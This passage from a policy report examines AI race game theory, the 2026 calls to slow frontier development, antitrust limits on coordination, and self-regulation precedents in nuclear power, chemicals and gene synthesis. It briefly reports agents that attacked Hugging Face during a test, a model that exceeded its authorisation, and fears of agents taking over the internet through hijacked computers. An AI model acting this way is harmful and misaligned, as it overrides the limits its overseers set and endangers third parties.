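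Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), while safety ranges only from 0 to 1. So if μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If μ is small, a team can easily win the race by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/n because each of the n teams is equally likely to win. The two balance when

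s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this case with two others, one in which teams know their own capability and one in which they know everyone's.

| Risk of disaster when μ = 2 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
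|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

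Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. If the enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, and the leader needs a lead of at least 1 to be completely safe. Anthropic's revised policy follows much the same logic, since the company would delay for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead.

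The model is not based on data, so its percentages are not forecasts, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. One is that precautions only slow a team down. In response to *AI arms race*, Armstrong's post on the web forum LessWrong about the paper, a reader suggested that a team might have to make its system safe in some respects for it to work well in the real world. OpenAI's shelved model is an example, since customers have little use for an AI that exceeds its authorisation. But some precautions, such as a long wait for outside testers to finish, mainly cause delay, and the model describes those better.

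The same reader wanted to add a government regulator, which the model lacks. The model also has only one race, with one possible disaster at the finish. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the race between AI companies continued. Companies could learn from the damage and change their behaviour, which the teams in the model can never do. The model is therefore too pessimistic about accidents that people survive, though it may still fit a final, irreversible step.

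Enmity also varies between pairs of rivals. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", yet he has asked American rivals to coordinate with him. The model assumes the same enmity between all teams, so it probably overstates how hard it would be for American companies to reach an agreement and understates how hard it would be to reach one with China.

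The finding about information is consistent with the case for verification, because knowing how capable a rival is can encourage gambling, while knowing whether it has kept its promise makes cooperation easier. The ideal inspector would confirm that a company had done its tests without revealing how advanced its model was. This is hard in practice because tests for dangerous abilities also measure capability. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust.

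### How trust, customers and liability could change the game

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, made the opposing case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but denied that a prisoner's dilemma is inevitable. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another to do so, when they all gain a lot from being careful together, and when they would all suffer if none were careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one. Customers, courts and the companies themselves can change each of these conditions.

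Suppose that customers in the two-company game care about safety, and that many of them leave a company that drops its safeguard while its rival keeps one. The payoff for dropping the safeguard alone then falls from 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping its own and only 2 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A still does better by dropping its own. Each company wants to keep its safeguard if the other does. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

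In this version, the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks B will keep the safeguard with probability p, keeping it is worth 3p to A, and dropping it is worth 2p + (1 − p). A does better by keeping it when p is more than one half. Two companies that would both rather be careful may still drop the safeguard if each doubts the other will keep it, so regular meetings, shared research and outside inspection can help even without penalties.

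Reputation loses much of its force once both companies have dropped the safeguard, because customers who dislike B's carelessness can no longer move to a more careful A. Liability for accidents, however, costs a careless company money whatever its rivals do. In the original game, an expected legal cost of more than 2 for dropping the safeguard would make keeping it A's better choice whether or not B does. Liability is therefore a stronger support than reputation for a safeguard that must survive a rival's defection, but it depends on courts and on victims who can prove what harmed them.

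Amodei calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Restraint could plausibly spread this way without a law, because AI researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

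The evidence is Amodei's own account, though, and he does not say how expensive the copied practices were. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. He also objects that a company seeking the most influence over others must race for the lead, which speeds up the field. Amodei concedes this tension and says that the approach works less well for a company that is behind.

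Companies' record on their 2023 White House promises fits a modest version of the cooperative case. They did best at labelling AI-made images, which costs little and loses few customers. Anthropic's pledge to pause was much more expensive to keep, and a good reputation was not enough to preserve it.

### Restraint as a way to avoid regulation

A company may also restrain itself because it fears a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out this theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law must spend time and money organising for it. If companies improve their behaviour enough, the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies that effort, and the companies avoid the law. The economists used membership of conservation groups in the United States to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic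 releases more as the threat grew.

The theory predicts that a company has less financial reason to keep a safeguard when the threat of regulation fades. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year, and the law it is trying to prevent would cost it $400 million a year. If the safeguard reduces the chance of the law from 40% to 20%, it saves an expected $80 million a year and is worth keeping. Later an election makes the law unlikely, and the safeguard reduces its chance only from 10% to 5%. The expected saving falls to $20 million a year, so the company has a financial reason to drop the safeguard, even though its models are as dangerous as before.

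Competition weakens this motive further. If Company A's good behaviour prevents a law, Company B escapes the law too, even if it did nothing, so each would rather the other bear the expense of restraint. Large companies are the most likely to bear it anyway, because legislators watch them most closely.

The timing of recent changes is consistent with the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules after Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, and companies offered more restraint after the attack on Hugging Face made regulation more likely. But this pattern is weak evidence, since the attack also gave companies direct reasons to be careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they loosened their rules because of competition.

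Some companies now say they want a law, which a simple version of the theory does not explain. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A company can support a moderate law to prevent a stricter one, but it may also just want its rivals to follow the same rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the bill in November to let stricter state laws stand and to add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would help to know whether OpenAI still supports the proposal with those changes.

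A better test will come in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If fear of regulation drives restraint, companies should show more restraint while bills are moving through Congress, and less if the bills fail and public attention turns elsewhere.

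### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

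The signatories, who faced the prisoner's dilemma themselves, wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao of OpenAI put it more strongly: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance because AI was helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling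 dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He thought that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
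3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with evaluators. In the game, evaluators shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed, but they don't reduce the temptation to cheat, so a company could let them in and still race. Limits on progress would directly restrain the race, but in September Anthropic did not promise to adopt them alone.

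Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk did not name any policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

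Altman's promise is a small example of the cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield hoped for, since one company's public step led its closest rival to promise the same. Matching was fairly easy because admitting evaluators does not give a competitor a lead of several months. Zuckerberg's response suggests that rivals may not match a step that does. If Meta kept its pace while Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, those two would be in the position of the company that gets 0.

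Critics doubted the executives' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would tend to preserve its lead. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thought the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs them.

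Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps hold off government oversight. He argued that Amodei should slow down his own company if he believes that development must slow down. One answer, based on the game, is that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer. But that excuse is weakest for the leading company. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the largest lead is least likely to lose the race by being careful.

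*The American Conservative* accused Amodei of nearly the opposite, wanting regulation because it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Its article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* added a financial motive, since a joint slowdown would let loss-making developers spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. This motive fits OpenAI, whose losses were growing, better than Anthropic, which Karpf says has had two profitable quarters in a row. The magazine also questioned the evaluators' independence and reported that Anthropic would pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

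A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. In the repeated game, each company keeps its safeguard out of self-interest, and the arrangement works because each gains from the others' restraint. The criticisms are still a reason to check who would write the limits, whether small and open-weight developers would have a say, and whether the evaluators could report bad news without losing their contracts.

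### Why antitrust law complicates an agreement

Antitrust law makes it hard for AI companies to simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, restricts agreements among competitors to produce less, which usually raise prices and leave customers with less choice. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could be characterised as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

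The difficulty goes beyond the wording of one statute, because companies that secretly agree to keep prices high have the same incentive as companies that agree to keep a safeguard. Each gains by breaking the agreement alone. The public wants price-fixing agreements to break down, and antitrust law helps break them. *The American Conservative* gave the example of American railway companies that lobbied for the publication of their rates so that no cartel member could secretly undercut the others. Inspection makes a safety agreement more stable in the same way, and a court might struggle to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

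Antitrust law leaves room for some cooperation on safety. Lehane said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. A 2014 policy statement from antitrust officials reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research only partially, according to Holland & Knight.

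Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Mondaq notes that the Department of Justice was reportedly considering new guidance, and that companies can already ask the department to review a planned collaboration.

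Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The waiver would let companies warn one another about a dangerous fault, while the exemption would let them decide together how quickly the public gets new products.

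Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He may be right about sharing warnings, but his argument leaves open whether rivals may agree to delay their models.

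Congress has considered a limited antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate's work on that bill stalled after a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the final bill's contents.

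Even if Congress passes the Banks–Schiff proposal, companies that share warnings under it would still face legal risk for agreeing to slow down. A law requiring every American developer to slow down would avoid that risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all US frontier developers would be the most effective method, since it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

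## When has self-regulation lasted in other industries?

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, biologists and internet engineers have all written rules for themselves, and some of those rules have lasted for decades. The rules worked best where somebody checked what members did and where members stood to lose more than they gained by breaking them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

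In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every American company that operates a nuclear power plant has belonged to it since. The companies oversee INPO jointly, but they gave it "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

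INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO's own staff and experienced people on loan from other plants. They watch how the plant's staff work, compare it with standards the industry helped write, and give the plant a grade.

A poor grade from INPO has consequences for a plant and its executives. At an annual conference, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of their plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO can go further by complaining to a company's board, and its pressure can lead the company to replace its executives or shut a plant down, according to its slides for a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says INPO works partly because a plant's grade affects its insurance rates.

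Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, according to the CSIS slides. Senior executives reviewed the dispute and gave INPO more authority. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that the executives believed another serious accident at any plant could ruin the industry for all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. They also had a direct financial reason, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every reactor to contribute if the damage from an accident at one of them exceeds that plant's insurance. Devanney, a blogger who prefers INPO to the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

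Rees also thought that INPO needed the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. INPO can still be slow. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without getting the changes it wanted. It finally wrote to the company's board in early 1988, and the chairman and president soon left.

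American plants became much safer and more reliable after 1979, but it's hard to know how much credit INPO deserves. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, and there were no plants outside INPO for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this lack of a comparison group is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins a programme at about the same time. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the steel in part of the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

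INPO has passed most of the tests of durability. It has outlasted several generations of executives and every president since Carter, and it survived the change in the 1990s that made many plants compete to sell their electricity. It was still inspecting plants in 2026. But the NRC may now be relying on it too heavily. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC is reducing its oversight at the White House's direction, and that the NRC's Ho Nieh has justified fewer inspections by saying the industry's safety culture is very strong. If Rees was right, that culture is strong partly because of the NRC's inspections.

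### Chemicals: Responsible Care

The chemical industry created its programme for a similar reason. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and made taking part a condition of membership.

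Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency plans. The codes required companies to work on reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company checked it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

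King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme in 2000. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

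Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of the programme, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, with faster progress after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to non-members.

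The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left during the period, which limited this test's ability to detect a gap. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

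Companies may also have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, in which case their slow progress would be little evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that might push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, but wouldn't directly change what its plant in Louisiana releases.

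Membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, a large increase given that average pollution was falling by about 4% a year. An earlier draft of the paper, which used a somewhat different sample, found increases of only 7% to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of its analyses. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version of the paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

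The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. With a simpler method, which matches each member's plant to a similar plant outside the programme, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 per 100 plants.

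The smaller figure is easier to believe. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. The 69% estimate assumes that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate of non-members. It is also significant only at the 10% level, which means that a result this strong would appear by chance up to one time in ten if the programme had no effect. Still, both methods suggest that Responsible Care made plants safer.

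Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, offer a convincing explanation of why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents is fairly cheap, because much of it depends on managers paying attention, and it saves the company money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so companies gained little by releasing less. The programme worked where companies already had a financial reason to act, and AI companies' record on their 2023 promises has a similar pattern.

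From 2005 the association required every member to hire an outside certifier, but there is no clear evidence that this fixed the programme's most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no measurable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a company can have without polluting less.

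The programme may also have weakened public oversight. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The programme also helped the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. This gave each member less reason to worry about other companies' safety.

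The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has lasted 37 years and spread to about 60 countries. In Finland alone, about a hundred companies take part each year, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by the Finnish industry association Kemianteollisuus. But the programme probably lasted partly because it required so little of companies, which have no reason to leave a programme that improves their reputation and never penalises them.

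### Biology: from Asilomar to gene synthesis

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

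The scientists' agreement operated alone for little more than a year before the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued official guidelines based on it in June 1976. Local committees reviewed experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its federal funding. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested the risks were lower than scientists had feared, and it was still revising them in 2024.

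Competition tested the guidelines early. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The researchers said they destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier, and they suffered no serious penalty. The NIH was stricter with Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost some of his federal grants after trying an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980.

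The scientists at Asilomar, which people often cite as a model for AI, had little money at stake because the biotechnology industry barely existed. Most of them also depended on a public funder that could enforce the guidelines. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many followed them voluntarily. They also had no effect on states that wanted weapons. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering.

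Biologists faced a more commercial version of the problem when companies began making DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule by post. In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check both the sequences and the customers who ordered them. Together they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

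By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. A company had to show that it could screen orders before it joined, but the consortium did not test it again. The rule has lasted since 2009 even though screening costs money and may lose a member some customers. But it doesn't cover the whole market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, estimated that members still had about 80% of the market. Roughly one order in five therefore probably went unscreened, though the share could be lower because some companies outside the consortium may screen too. The customers who most need checking are also the most likely to look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

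Government guidance did little to close this gap while it was voluntary. NSCEB (2024), a national commission on biotechnology that reports to Congress, reported that in 2024 the official guidance still differed from the consortium's protocol and no American law required a supplier to act on a suspicious order. The commission also warned that screening would not stop a sophisticated group or state, which could make the DNA without a supplier.

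NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 for federally funded research. Laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software that a federal agency has tested. The agency will also run mock attacks on suppliers to see what gets through. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

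The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could cancel it. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January, would require all gene-synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

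The largest American suppliers support a law for the whole market, and they have a good commercial reason to, because for 17 years they have paid for screening while some competitors have not. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees this support as one of the main reasons a law now looks possible, but also warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulator. The consortium's voluntary rule did not remove the need for a law, but it was useful preparation for one because it showed that companies could screen orders and still make a profit.

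### Rules that cross borders

The cases so far mostly concern one country. Technology companies tried something more ambitious in April 2018, when Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and 31 others signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. The year before, governments had carried out two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history. American officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia for NotPetya, which cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

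The signatories promised to protect their customers everywhere, help users defend themselves, work together on security, and not help any government attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". More than 100 other companies joined later, but the first signatories did not include Apple, Google, Amazon, or any Chinese or Russian company.

The accord has lasted, and its members were still lobbying at the United Nations in 2024, but it has no inspectors or penalties. Governments usually keep their cyberattacks secret, so outsiders have little chance of learning that a signatory helped with one. The word "innocent" also leaves room for work against military targets. Members benefit from sharing information about threats, so they would probably keep doing it without any promise. No government signed the accord, and there is no good evidence that it has restrained one.

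Internet standards have done far better amid the same rivalry. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body with no formal membership, has published most of the internet's basic technical rules since 1986. Engineers from rival companies and countries, including some from China's Huawei, argue over drafts until they reach "rough consensus". Almost everyone follows the resulting standards, although they are voluntary.

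Networks keep to the shared standard because one that drops it alone can no longer exchange data with the rest of the world, so it loses far more than it gains. In the game between Company A and Company B, by contrast, a company got the highest payoff by dropping the safeguard alone. A network's loss is also immediate, and no inspector or court has to impose it. China blocks many foreign websites, but it runs its networks on the same basic standards as everyone else. When American sanctions on Huawei made it risky for American companies to work with Huawei on technical standards, the US government changed its rules in 2020 so that they could continue.

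The same engineers have had much less success with a rule that mainly benefits people other than those who follow it. In 2000 the task force recommended that every network block outgoing traffic with a false return address, which attackers use to hide where an attack comes from. Each network pays for its own filtering, but the victims it protects are mostly elsewhere. More than twenty years later, many networks still did not do it. The task force had the same procedures and members in both cases, but who paid and who benefited was different. Most AI safeguards resemble the filtering rule, because the company pays for them and other people get most of the benefit.

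### The conditions for lasting rules, and how far AI meets them

Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, later listed three things that effective programmes have in common, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: an outside threat that can discipline members, an impartial check on whether members comply, and a forum in which members can change the rules. The cases here strongly support the first two. They also suggest that it matters whether rivals can gain by cheating and how many rivals stay outside the programme.

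| | Does one member's failure hurt the others? | Does anyone check conduct? | Does a defector pay for it? | Does nearly everyone take part? | Can a company gain much by cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the US | No |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| NIH guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes, if publicly funded | Not private companies | Sometimes |
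| Gene-synthesis consortium | Partly | On joining | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Basic internet standards | Partly | Automatically | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Just starting | Rarely | No | Yes |

Frontier AI is a small industry, which should help self-regulation last. INPO has had 27 members at times, and only six companies signed the White House Accord. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the attack led to demands for rules on all of them. But AI companies depend on each other's safety less than nuclear operators do. No law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and a scandal at one developer may send customers to another.

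Outside checks on AI companies are improving, as the accord will bring in outside auditors and evaluators are starting work at Anthropic. Responsible Care's experience suggests that outside auditors may change very little if they only confirm that a company has controls. The accord's auditors must also assess whether the controls work, but each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor. Nuclear operators pay for INPO together, so no single plant can dismiss it. AI companies could copy that arrangement without waiting for Congress.

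INPO's reports are confidential, which may make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes. This is also a reason not to insist that every report be public. The secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same plants and can close them. The accord also lets companies keep their auditors' findings private, but no American regulator has comparable powers over frontier models. Backing private auditors with such a regulator would be a form of co-regulation.

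Competition is the biggest difference from nuclear power. When INPO began, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility that shut a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a less careful one. An AI company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. Chinese developers are also outside the accord, and they offer models that American customers can download. INPO did not face this problem, because a badly run reactor overseas could not sell electricity to American customers. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War did form a world association to share lessons and review one another's plants, but it has no regulator like the NRC behind it.

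Some AI rules could work more like internet standards. A label that marks an image as made by AI is useful only if other companies' software can read it, so a company gains by using the same format as its rivals. This may help explain why companies kept their 2023 promise on labelling better than their other promises from that year. A rule requiring a month of safety tests before a model's release gives companies no such reason to comply, because the model works just as well for customers if the company skips the tests.

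Governments can give companies a financial reason to stay in a voluntary agreement when the technology does not. Hopkins argues that if the United States requires screening from anyone who sells synthetic DNA there, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep their American customers, without a treaty. Frontier AI developers also want American customers, so a similar requirement could lead some companies that never signed the accord to adopt its safeguards. It would work less well for open-weight models, which a foreign developer can give away without selling anything in the United States.

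## What made international technology agreements last or fail?

A government can use access to its market to influence foreign companies, but only those that want to sell there. Treaties can reach more companies, because each member government applies the rules at home. Some technology treaties have outlasted the leaders who signed them by half a century. Others failed within months, or stayed in force while a member cheated for years.

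### Do treaties achieve their aims?

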